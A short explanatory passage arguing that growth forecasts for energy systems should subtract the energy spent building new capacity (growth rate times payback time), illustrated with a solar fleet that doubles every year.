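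It is a mistake to ignore the energy that new power plants use before they produce any. The share of an energy system's output that goes into building more of it equals its growth rate multiplied by its energy payback time. A fleet of solar panels that doubles every year, with a payback time of one year, would use 69 per cent of its output to build the next panels and leave 31 per cent for factories and robots. A forecast that counts all of the output as available is therefore about 1.7 doublings too early. With a payback time of 1.6 years, building the new panels would take more energy than the fleet produced, so it could not double every year without energy from another source.
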